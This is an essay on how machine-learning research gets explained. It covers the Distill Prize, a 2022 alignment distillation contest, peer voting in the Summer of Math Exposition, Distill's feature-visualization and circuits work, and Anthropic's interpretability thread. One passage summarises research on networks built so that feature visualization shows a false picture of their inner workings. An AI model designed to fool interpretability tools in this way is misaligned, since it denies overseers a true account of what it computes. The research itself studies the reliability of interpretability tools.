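The prize began with $125,000, enough for 12 awards. Distill lists the funders as Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which also handled the logistics. The prize was legally separate from the journal. People could nominate any work but their own. Starting in 2018, the committee planned to choose winners by the end of February each year, for work done before January 1.

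Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000, a fifth of the total, and gave its reasons in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. It hoped the prize would encourage researchers to understand machine-learning systems deeply, which might make harmful side effects less likely. It also wanted to get to know researchers who think and write clearly about these systems, because it expected them to be more open to thinking about the risks of advanced AI. Clear explanation might also make machine learning more interpretable over time, but this was not a major consideration.

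Open Philanthropy estimated a 60% chance that the prize would run just as well without its grant, a 30% chance that it would run less well, and a 10% chance that it would not go ahead. Open Philanthropy was unusually frank for a funder in implying that its money would probably make no difference. But its estimate covered only how well someone would administer the prize, and didn't include the possibility that the committee would have the money and the nominations and still not pick a winner.

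Distill's editors reported that by August 2018, almost six months after the first deadline, they had received 59 submissions and had not made an award. Several were lecture series with many hours of content, which the editors had not expected and had no good way to evaluate. They also blamed their own perfectionism for the delay. They set a new target of Thanksgiving that year, though by then the journal itself had left them badly overworked.

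In September 2026 the prize's web page still listed no winners, and there seems to be no public record of an award. The prize probably never went to anyone, since it was meant to give explainers recognition and any award would very likely have been announced.

If, hypothetically, nine of the 59 submissions were 20-hour lecture series and the other 50 took an hour each, one careful judge would need 230 hours to go through them all once. The size of the award probably made judging harder, because a committee that gives one person $10,000 for the best explanation of the year has to be fairly sure that it is better than the others, including those in different formats. The editors could have limited the length of submissions, or asked nominators to choose one lecture from each series.

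### The 2022 student contest

EA Berkeley, a student group in the effective altruism movement, ran the AI Safety Distillation Contest in spring 2022. The organizer got the idea from a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that called for more distillers. Entrants chose a confusing paper or post about alignment, preferably from a list, and explained all or part of it more clearly. They also had to add a new example or application, which made it harder to submit a mere paraphrase. The *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* gave a deadline of May 27, a week later than the organizer had first announced.

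Students from 26 universities took part, and the organizer had 48 entries after removing duplicates and earlier drafts. Five judges, all of whom worked on alignment, split the entries so that two scored each one, which meant about 19 entries per judge on average. They gave points for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, and could add unlimited points for an "X-factor", a strength that the other categories missed. They also gave each entry an overall rating from 1 to 10 and were told to ignore the rubric when doing so.

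Some judges score more generously than others, so the organizer divided each score by that judge's average:

adjusted score = score ÷ the judge's average score.

A score of 50 from a judge who averages 40 becomes 1.25. A score of 30 from a stricter judge who averages 24 also becomes 1.25, because each score is 25% above that judge's average.

Nineteen entries scored above 1 with both judges, slightly more than the number of prizes. The organizer ranked all the adjusted scores for these entries together and added each entry's two ranks, so an entry ranked third and tenth had a total of 13. The lowest totals won. She also looked again at entries that one judge had put above average and the other below. One of them had an average high enough for a prize anyway. The disagreement came from a mistake in the record of the scores, and the entry received $500.

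The adjustment assumes that every judge read an equally good batch. With only about 19 entries each, one judge could easily have had a weaker batch, in which a mediocre entry would come out above average. The X-factor could also distort the results. Suppose a judge with 19 entries and an average of 40 gives one of them 38 extra points. The average rises to 42, so another entry with 41 points falls from above average to below it. Adding up places instead of scores limits the effect of a single very high score, but only among entries that have passed the first cut.

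These flaws matter less in a contest with many small prizes. The organizer had 17 to give, so for most of them she only had to separate roughly the top third of entries from the rest, whereas the Distill committee had to find the best work among entries that included entire courses.

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first prize, advertised at $2,500, for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains Wentworth's research program on the kinds of agents that selection processes such as evolution or training tend to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard won second prize, advertised at $1,250, for *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, which distills a paper showing that one small alteration can fool an image classifier on most of the images it is added to. Six other students received $500 each, and nine received $250 each. The prizes totaled $9,000, a little less than a single Distill Prize.

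The organizer estimated that she spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest and that others spent about 70. The total of 130 to 150 hours, including advertising and fundraising, is about three hours per entry. She advised future organizers to allow more time for judging than they think they need.

She judged the contest's success mainly by the people she found through it. Of the 165 people who registered an interest, 30 were from Berkeley, and five of those submitted entries. Most of the five had had no previous contact with her group. A couple of the newcomers joined its reading groups or came to its social events, and one was about to attend an effective altruism conference. Other people asked her for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. After asking Wentworth for feedback, she reported that the first-prize winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a program that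 trains new alignment researchers.

All of this happened within a few months of the contest, too early to show what the winners would do with their careers. Nobody seems to have published a later follow-up of the winners as a group. Even if many of them now work on alignment, they might well have entered the field anyway, since they could already explain a difficult alignment paper. A fairer test would compare the winners with the students who just missed a prize.

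There is much less evidence that readers learned anything. The organizer, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful, and a couple of other people told her they did too. Before the contest, someone had warned that a distillation could seem good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. Using judges from the field was a sensible response, but such judges already understand the ideas, so they have to guess whether a newcomer would follow the explanation.

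### Peer voting in the Summer of Math Exposition

The Summer of Math Exposition grew out of a job advertisement. Grant Sanderson, who runs 3Blue1Brown, was hiring a few interns in 2021 and asked applicants what they would make with a day a week for their own project. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Grant Sanderson (@3blue1brown)*, that 2,500 people applied and that he kept thinking they should make their projects without him. So he offered everyone a deadline and promised to feature five entries in a video. He organized the contest with James Schloss, and Brilliant, an online learning company, later put up $1,000 for each winner.

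In 3Blue1Brown's *The Summer of Math Exposition* (2021), the organizers asked for clarity, motivation, novelty and memorability. Motivation meant that people should see within 30 seconds why they should care. Novelty meant an experience they couldn't easily find elsewhere online, which could be a better treatment of a common topic. Entries could be videos, articles, games or anything else that was new and free to use. The organizers counted more than 1,300 entries when submissions closed, but later gave the number as over 1,200.

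Sanderson has since found that watching 100 entries and writing the feedback he wants to give takes him about two weeks of full-time work. At that rate, 1,200 entries would take almost six months. He and Schloss therefore had the entrants do the first round of judging. Anyone who wanted to reach the final had to spend an hour on it.

The SoME1 organizers first considered asking each entrant to rank five others. Instead they used Gavel, a program for judging hackathons (short programming competitions). 3Blue1Brown's *SoME1 results* describes how a judge using Gavel picks the better of two entries, then compares the second with a third, and so on. Judges therefore don't have to give each explanation a numerical score.

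Gavel turns these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each entry a strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, the chance that a judge prefers A is

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If A has a strength of 3 and its opponent has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of the time. The program looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes, so beating a strong entry counts for more than beating a weak one. It can also rank two entries that nobody has compared directly, as long as comparisons with other entries connect them.

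The program also estimates how trustworthy each judge is. A common way to do this is to give the judge a reliability *r* between 0 and 1, so that the chance of choosing A becomes

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

A judge with *r* = 1 follows the model above. A judge with *r* = ½ has a 50% chance of choosing either entry, however good the entries are, so that judge's votes provide no information about them. Accounting for reliability protects the ranking against careless voters. But the program can only estimate reliability from how well a judge agrees with everyone else, so an expert who notices an error that most people miss could look unreliable.

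The entrants made about 13,000 comparisons, less than 2% of the roughly 720,000 possible pairs. After the first comparison, a judge views only one new entry each time, so this works out to about 11 viewings per entry, compared with two in the student contest. At five minutes per viewing, that would be more than 1,000 hours of unpaid judging.

After about 7,000 comparisons, the top 100 stayed fairly stable. This suggests the ranking wasn't random, but a stable ranking can still be skewed if many judges share a bias. Some entrants thought the contest was only for videos and voted against everything else. Sanderson and Schloss had to look through many of the other entries themselves to find good ones that had missed the top 100.

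One entrant described the judging in a blog post, *Summer of Math Exposition* (2021). He compared 21 entries in a day and had to force himself to apply the official criteria, because he kept deciding by whether he liked an entry. He noticed that some other judges didn't seem to try to apply them. He also scored each entry in a spreadsheet to help him choose, and his scores became less generous as the day went on. The adjustment in the student contest would not correct for this, because it uses one average for everything a judge has read. Comparing neighboring entries should reduce the problem, since a judge's standards change little between one entry and the next.

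The entries ranged from elementary school to nearly doctoral level, and some were too advanced for him. He could not tell how novel those were, and he wondered whether he had marked some down for clarity only because he lacked the background.

Sanderson only needed the voting to get the five best entries into the top 100. He then went through the finalists with help from friends who also explain mathematics. He found it hard to compare an entry on a wonderful topic with one that had a single brilliant picture. The first winners covered the curve of light at the bottom of a mug, windows that cast hidden images, Bézier curves, lock patterns and a theorem about the areas of polygons.

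### Later rounds and what the entrants gained

The contest drew several hundred entries in 2022, according to the Rényi Institute's *Percolation by Spectral Collective wins SoME2* (2024). Three of the Hungarian institute's researchers were among the five winners. Their video explains their specialty, percolation, to outsiders. In percolation, each link of a grid is open or closed at random, and the video shows why the grid's behavior changes abruptly at a certain probability.

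For the third round, in 2023, the organizers replaced Gavel with a custom system that made it easier for judges to leave written comments. The trading firm Jane Street announced its support in *We're sponsoring SoME3*. That year's prizes totaled $15,000, with $1,000 for each of five winners and $500 for each of 20 honorable mentions. The Summer of Math Exposition website lists winning entries about making pictures out of string and smoothing the edges of pixel art.

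Sanderson told Patel that the money made little difference. He thought that entering for the expected winnings was a terrible plan. The $5,000 in prize money, spread over 1,200 entries, came to about $4 each. He also thought that prizes of $100,000 would do harm, because people would overestimate their chances and spend their own money on their entries.

He thinks entrants gain more from being seen. In 2022 more than 100 of the videos had over 10,000 views within two weeks, before he had started choosing winners. He attributes this to YouTube recommending videos partly by what the same people have watched. The judges all watched videos from one pool, so when a few of these became popular, YouTube began to suggest the others. This is a guess about how YouTube works, but it would explain why unknown channels did so well. If 1% of 10,000 viewers each saved an hour, they would save 100 hours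 in total, as long as the careful author in the earlier example worked, but nobody measured whether viewers saved any time.

In 2024 Sanderson supported a community-run version with no prizes or winners. He wrote in 3Blue1Brown's *SoMEπ* that most of the benefit came from a shared deadline and a period when peers review everyone's work. This goes further than his earlier remark to Patel that a mere "watch fest" would appeal to people less than a contest would. The latest round seems to be the fourth official one, which Sanderson announced in the *3Blue1Brown mailing list* in May 2025.

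### Finding judges and paying authors

Newcomers know whether they could follow an explanation but often can't tell whether it is right, while experts can check it but have forgotten what used to be confusing. The Summer of Math Exposition could rely on amateurs for the first round of judging partly because it steered entrants towards topics amateurs could judge. The organizers warned that an entry that assumed some algebraic geometry might be beyond the judges, and that its substance had to be clear within five to ten minutes. They regretted this because they thought lessons for a small audience can be the most valuable. Research debt mostly concerns material for small audiences, so peer voting would work less well for it unless the voters came from the field.

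A contest for research explanations could have experts check that the entries are correct and then test the entries on newcomers. If ten newcomers each spent an hour on every one of the 48 student entries and answered questions, the tests would take 480 hours, more than three times all the work that went into the contest. Testing only the 19 entries that both judges put above average would take 190 hours, still more than the whole contest took. But the tests would show whether the newcomers had learned anything, and the organizers could ask their own new members to take part.

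For authors, the problem is that a prize pays only after they have done the work. Prize money in the student contest averaged about $190 per entry, and a single $10,000 award would have averaged about $170 for each of the 59 Distill submissions. At either rate, an author who spends 100 hours on an explanation, as Distill's authors often did, would average less than $2 an hour.

Someone suggested to the organizer of the student contest that she pay for every entry above a certain standard, to reduce uncertainty for entrants. She liked the idea of rewarding more people but couldn't think of a standard that would track quality. If she had promised money for 1,000 words on two papers, she might have put off someone whose best entry would have been 1,500 words on one. A funder could avoid this by paying authors in advance, based on an outline and earlier work, but would have to accept some bad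 explanations.

Prizes therefore suit people who can afford to work for nothing, such as students, hobbyists and researchers with a salary. A prize can show them that someone values a good explanation, and the deadline may get them to finish one. But Olah and Carter had said that distillers needed reliable jobs, and nobody can plan a year's work around the chance of winning $500 or even $10,000.

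## Interpretability: Distill's articles, self-published threads and courses

Distill's founders wrote many of their best explanations about their own field, interpretability, and unlike most people who enter prizes, they were paid a salary to do the underlying research. From 2017 to 2021, Olah, Carter and their colleagues, at first mostly at Google Brain and later at OpenAI, published a series of Distill articles on how a neural network recognizes images. Most of the articles examine InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which won a well-known image-classification contest in 2014, so readers could recognize neurons from earlier articles.

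### How feature visualization works

Each neuron in the network computes a number from the image, called its activation, which is high when the image contains whatever the neuron responds to. The photographs with the highest activations may not reveal what that is. If they all show a dog on a lawn, the neuron might be responding to the dog, the grass or both. Feature visualization avoids this ambiguity by building an image from scratch.

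Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explain the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017). When researchers train a network, they adjust its weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons, and leave the images alone. In feature visualization they leave the weights alone and adjust the image *x*. The computer starts from random noise, works out how the neuron's activation *a*(*x*) would change with each pixel, and takes a small step uphill:

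*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + η∇*a*(*x*ₖ),

where η is the step size. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the image gives evidence about causes.

This simple version of the method fails because it fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples. Olah and his co-authors don't fully understand them, but attribute them partly to the steps at which the network skips or merges neighboring positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

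Researchers therefore constrain the image, usually in one of three ways. They can penalize differences between neighboring pixels, for example by maximizing

*a*(*x*) − λ∑(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over neighboring pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This suppresses the noise but also blurs real edges. They can shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes keep growing. Or they can use a second model, trained on real photographs, to keep the image realistic. That gives the most lifelike pictures, but then nobody can be sure which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

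Most images in *Feature Visualization* were made over 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to five degrees and changes in size of up to 5%. They also rely on a change of coordinates, which was probably the article's main technical contribution. The program adjusts the strengths of coarse and fine wave patterns, scaled so that all have equal energy, rather than adjusting pixels directly, and it treats colors in a similar way. This doesn't change which images are best, but it makes them easier to find, much as a lower condition number helps gradient descent in Goh's article. It produced better pictures, and produced them faster. Olah and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

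A single picture can still give the wrong impression. One neuron's picture showed eyes and downward curves, so the neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several pictures, optimizing them to differ from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron was mostly responding to fur. Photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

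The core idea of *Feature Visualization* dated from 2009. The article arranges ten earlier pieces of work on a single scale, from no constraint to using only real photographs, and explains what each added. This is distillation in Olah and Carter's sense because it replaced a list of competing tricks with one trade-off. The article also came with open-source code and pictures of every channel in the network (a channel is one detector applied at every position in the image).

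### From single neurons to a map of the network

Knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't tell anyone what the network does with it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and five colleagues, combines feature visualization with attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to a decision. They use a simple estimate:

contribution = activation × (change in the output per unit of activation).

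If a neuron has an activation of 3, and each extra unit of activation would raise the score for "Labrador retriever" by 0.2, its contribution is about 0.6. On the web page, readers see the neuron's picture instead of its index number. In a photograph of a Labrador, they can find a detector for floppy ears, see where it responded, and check which breeds it counted towards. They can also see which earlier detectors activated it.

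The network has too many neurons to inspect like this, so the article also shows how to combine neurons that tend to respond together into a few groups. There are few enough groups to inspect for a single image, but the program has to compute new ones for every image.

Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and three colleagues wanted an overview of the whole network. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), they ran a million training images through the network and recorded, for each image, the activations of one layer at one random position. Each record is a list of perhaps 512 numbers. An algorithm placed the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each cell and drew a feature visualization of each average.

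In the atlas for a middle layer, animal heads gradually give way to fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Carter and colleagues could also look up which features count towards a class. For "fireboat", the network combines windows, a crane and water, though windows alone count more towards "streetcar". The atlas also helped them find mistakes and see why, for example, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale can change the network's answer to "great white shark".

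The atlas covers only the kinds of images that went into it. Its smooth paths, such as the one from water through beach to cliffs, exist on the flat map, and nobody knows what they correspond to in the original 512 dimensions. The atlas is a very good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test on real images, as in the baseball test.

### The Circuits thread and the curve detectors

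Distill began its circuits thread in March 2020 with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed studying neural networks neuron by neuron. The paper made three claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It deliberately stated these claims strongly, following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about living cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, while the third was badly wrong.

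Curve detectors were their most thoroughly tested example. These are neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover almost every orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and his colleagues examined one of these neurons. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. The images that activated it strongly were almost all curves.

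Weak activations are much more common, however, and many of the images that caused them seemed to have no curve. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency, so that an activation of 10 that occurs 1% of the time counts as much as an activation of 1 that occurs 10% of the time. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

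They considered 55% consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labeling errors and noise. This explanation has some support, because Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and visualizations later revealed faint curves he had missed. But the visualizations come from the same family of methods whose reliability was in question. The 55% figure would be weak evidence on its own.

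The evidence from the weights is better. A curve detector gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. For one of these, with activation *e* at each position, the later neuron computes roughly

*a*(*p*) = max(0, *b* + ∑*w*(*d*)*e*(*p* + *d*)),

where *p* is a position in the image, *b* is a constant and *d* runs over a 5 × 5 grid of positions around *p*. When the researchers drew the 25 weights as a small picture, the positive ones formed a curve. So the later neuron responds when the simpler detector finds a piece of curve at each point along a longer one.

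Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curve covers five positions with a weight of 0.4 each, and that *b* is −1. A complete curve gives 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, so the neuron responds. A fragment that covers two positions gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which the formula sets to zero. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights, so a curve bending the other way lowers the total further.

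If this is how the network detects curves, people should be able to build a curve detector themselves. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying them from the trained network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues report in *Curve Circuits* (2021) that these neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained network's do, across a range of sizes and orientations. The researchers also deleted a detector for right-facing heads and necks, which caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, according to Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*.

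A hand-built copy shows that the proposed method works, but not that the network uses nothing else. Olah and his colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a detector's activation by several standard deviations, so even their best-understood neurons are fragile.

### Cars, dogs and superposition

Another circuit in *Zoom In* led to a problem that researchers have worked on ever since. In a middle layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, so its weights are as easy to read as those of a curve detector. But in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in one neuron.

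Olah and his colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature is an arrow in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read off a feature, the network calculates how far the neurons' combined activation points along that feature's arrow, and sets negative results to zero.

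| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are exactly right when one feature is present and at half strength when two are. The arrangement works well as long as the features, such as cars and dogs, rarely occur together.

Superposition makes a network harder to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They had covered about 80% of the early layers, so most of the neurons they didn't understand were in later layers.

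Four years later, Liv Gorton went back to the same neurons with a new tool. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, from which it can rebuild an approximation *x̂*. Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ∑*f*ᵢ,

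so the list has to be accurate but use few features at a time. For the layer with the main curve detectors, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as neurons.

*Curve Detectors* had reported gaps in the range of orientations. Neurons that detect double curves only partly explained these gaps. Gorton found more curve detectors in the gaps, spread across neurons. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent features people can understand. This supports the original claim about features, but it also suggests that looking for them in single neurons was often a mistake.

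### Anthropic's thread after Distill

Olah helped found Anthropic. In December 2021, five months after Distill's editors announced their break, his team there started the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website for its research on transformers. The team wrote that it would previously have submitted to Distill, and that it was now following David Ha's example of publishing on a standalone website.

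The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, reverse-engineered small language models by hand. The team also published exercises, rough video talks, a description of its software for inspecting large models, and a tool for connecting Python programs to interactive diagrams. In 2022 it published evidence that "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it, account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published the same year, studied the packing problem in networks small enough to understand completely. In 2023 the team used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

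The website kept much of Distill's style, including interactive figures and long explanations for readers outside the team. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, citing Distill's debate on adversarial examples as a model, and several reported replications. The team also posts short notes on unfinished work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), it asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah used one to revisit the 2021 framework in light of later work on features, a kind of revision that journals seldom have room for.

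Self-publishing removed the outside editor. Distill's usual editors had conflicts of interest with *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, so Ian Goodfellow handled the review of the first and Justin Gilmer the second. The change was gradual because the Circuits thread had already loosened the rules.

| | Ordinary Distill article | Circuits thread | Anthropic's thread |
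| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides to publish | An editor, after review | Earlier authors, or an uninvolved editor if they disagree | Anthropic |
| Outside criticism | Public reviews | Comments invited from experts | Comments invited on some papers |
| Unfinished work | Rarely | Yes | Yes, in regular updates |

Short notes on Anthropic's site often name an editor, but the editors of the two updates above were Anthropic colleagues. The company can therefore publish quickly, and it also decides which of its results the public sees. That control matters more than it would have for InceptionV1, which anyone can download and check.

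In the two main papers of March 2025, for example, Anthropic presented a way to trace the steps a language model takes in answering a single prompt, and applied it to its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers could follow it from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". They said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the same model, but they can apply the method to open models. The website Neuronpedia, which hosts interactive tools for this, announced collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025 and 2026.

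The *Transformer Circuits Thread* is still active. RSS Parrot's automated relay of the site's feed lists a paper from July 6, 2026. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude can report on and reason with a small set of its representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

### Learning to do the research

Interpretability researchers need more than clear articles because they have to run experiments inside a network. The Distill group had started to help with this. Many of its articles linked to notebooks, and OpenAI released Microscope, a website with visualizations of nine vision models, partly to support the Circuits project. The group also ran an open Slack channel where newcomers could ask for small projects.

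In June 2020, Olah counted more than 300 people in the channel. About 20 were active, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits. By January 2021 the channel had more than 600 members. The finished thread had nine articles by nine people, six of whom had written *Zoom In* together at OpenAI. The thread was meant to include critical commentary from experts, but its Distill page lists only articles. So the channel helped a few of its many readers start research, but most of the published articles came from one lab.

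Language models raised the practical barrier, and Neel Nanda did more than most to lower it. He had worked on the *Mathematical Framework* at Anthropic, and when he left to do independent research he found the public software frustrating. He wrote TransformerLens, a free code library that lets people load an open language model and record and change what happens at each step. Its design draws on an in-house tool that Anthropic had described but not released. In December 2022 he also published a long glossary explaining the main ideas and a list of 200 open problems with notes on where a beginner might start.

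In his problem list, Nanda told newcomers which problems were still open and roughly how hard they were, so they could see that there was work left for them and credit to earn. Even excellent exposition leaves this out. Thurston had found that mathematicians stayed away from foliations partly because they thought he would prove everything himself.

Callum McDougall developed ARENA, a course of several weeks in London that teaches this material and trains people for technical work on AI safety. Anyone can use its exercises online. In the part on interpretability, students build a transformer from scratch and then use TransformerLens to find induction heads in a small model. Later they reproduce a published circuit that helps the language model GPT-2 choose the right name to complete a sentence. Because they have to write code that works, they find out quickly if they have misunderstood something,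 whereas a reader of an article, even an interactive one, may never notice.

Some teachers also use the original articles. The class files for a Princeton course in neuroscience and psychology include a copy of *Zoom In*.

### When a clear picture misleads

Polished feature visualizations are persuasive, but for several years hardly anyone checked whether they helped people predict what a neuron would do. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, published in 2021. They showed people reference images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly. Some people saw images made with the method from Distill, and others saw ordinary photographs. Both groups then had to say which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

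| Reference images | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% |
| Photographs | 92% |

The visualizations clearly helped, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. People were also slower and less confident with the visualizations.

The test favored photographs in one respect, because the new images were photographs too. Feature visualization is supposed to be better at separating causes from things that merely occur together, but the task didn't require that. So in a follow-up the same year, Zimmermann and colleagues covered different parts of a photograph and asked people which version would activate the neuron more. The optimized images still gave no clear advantage over natural ones.

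In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues went further, in *Don't trust your eyes*, and built networks that fool the method. They exploited the fact that the search starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. In effect, a neuron in such a network computes

*s*(*x*)*g*(*x*) + (1 − *s*(*x*))*h*(*x*),

where *s*(*x*) is close to 1 for a photograph and close to 0 for an artificial image. On photographs the neuron does its normal job, *g*. During feature visualization it computes *h*, which the builder can choose so that the search produces any picture at all. Someone who relied on the pictures would get a completely false account of a network that still classifies photographs normally.

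A milder form of the problem appears even when InceptionV1 hasn't been tampered with. Geirhos and his colleagues found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from photographs, at least until the last layers. They also proved that feature visualization can be reliable only for a very restricted class of functions that doesn't include neural networks in general.

These results weaken the work on curve detectors less than they weaken claims based on the pictures alone. *Zoom In* gives seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, and only one is feature visualization. The others include photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights, and someone who read the weights of a tampered network would have a fair chance of noticing the extra machinery. Olah and his colleagues had also written in 2017 that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory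 understanding. But it is easy to forget that caution when looking at a striking picture, and readers of the atlases see thousands of pictures without the other six kinds of evidence.

The choice of network may have made neural networks look easier to interpret than they are. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan's group say they used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Zimmermann and two colleagues later tested how well people could interpret nine vision models and found that none of the newer ones was easier than GoogLeNet, despite being larger or more accurate.

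Research on language models has mostly moved away from optimized images, partly because text has no pixels to adjust smoothly. Researchers usually show the passages that activate a feature most, then change the feature and see how the model's answer changes. Strongly activating passages can mislead in the same way as strongly activating photographs, because they show little about the weaker activations that make up most of a feature's behavior.

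### How much of the progress came from explanation

Good explanation is hard to separate from good results here, because the same people produced both. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* and praised it for making concrete, testable claims that people might be able to build a field on. Olah and his colleagues acknowledged that other researchers had already suggested versions of two of the three claims. A plainly written paper could also have made all three just as testable.

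*Feature Visualization* is the best evidence that explanation itself had an effect, since most of its ideas were already in print. After 2017, its version of the method became the one that other researchers used and tested. Borowski and Geirhos both chose it, which was easy because the article gave the settings and the code. Good explanation made the method's flaws easier to find, and that may be as valuable as the time it saved admirers. Similarly, the original group working on curve detectors had described the gaps in its work openly and in detail, so Gorton, an outsider, could fill them four years later.

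Distill may also have brought people into interpretability research. Gabriel Goh wrote his article on momentum in 2017 with help from Olah and Carter. By 2020 he was working with them at OpenAI, where he found the first of the recurring patterns they called circuit motifs. He was already a capable researcher, so he might well have ended up there anyway.

Money probably matters more for the later work. Anthropic pays a team to do this research and gives it access to models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Tracing a prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku takes a lot of computing power and staff, and clear writing can't replace either. Funding also paid for the explanations, since Anthropic's researchers write up their work for outsiders as part of their jobs. The explanations gave people without such jobs a way into the field, through Nanda's library, the problem list and ARENA.

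Clear explanation can also send people in the wrong direction. After Anthropic's 2023 paper, sparse autoencoders became one of the most popular topics in interpretability. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give them lower priority. Anthropic continued to build on related methods. Newcomers who chose the topic because it had the best tutorials may have spent months on something less useful than it looked, though negative results like DeepMind's also depend on many people having tried the method.

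In January 2025, Lee Sharkey and a large group of researchers from several organizations wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field's methods still needed conceptual and practical improvements before it could deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. They added that researchers lack agreed ways to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct. Olah and his colleagues had made nearly the same complaint in *Zoom In* five years earlier. By 2025 many more people understood the problem and had better tools for working on it, but they had not solved it.

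## Alignment: the 2022 call for distillers and what followed

Interpretability researchers could explain much of their work with pictures of what a network responds to. Many other alignment researchers wrote mathematics and long arguments, which they posted on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum. In April 2022 one of these researchers, John Wentworth, published *Call For Distillers*, in which he asked for people to specialize in explaining this work.

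### Two jobs for a distiller

Wentworth thought many technical alignment researchers were "bad-to-mediocre" at making their ideas intelligible, and that even the better writers needed a lot of time to do it. His example was his own recent post arguing that two definitions of abstraction are equivalent. One defines an abstraction as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, and the other as the information that still matters far away. The temperature of a gas roughly fits both, since anyone can estimate it from many small samples, and it is most of what matters about the gas to someone across the room. Explaining the result took so much work that Wentworth published it about two months after he had the rough mathematics. He still didn't think the explanation was all that good, and he had not yet written a post that explained well why the result was interesting.

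Wentworth proposed two roles. One is the independent distiller, who takes other people's published research, explains its purpose, invents new examples and finds the main intuition behind the argument. His example was Rob Miles, who explains alignment research on YouTube. Miles aims at a more general audience than Wentworth had in mind, but people in the field had found the videos useful too.

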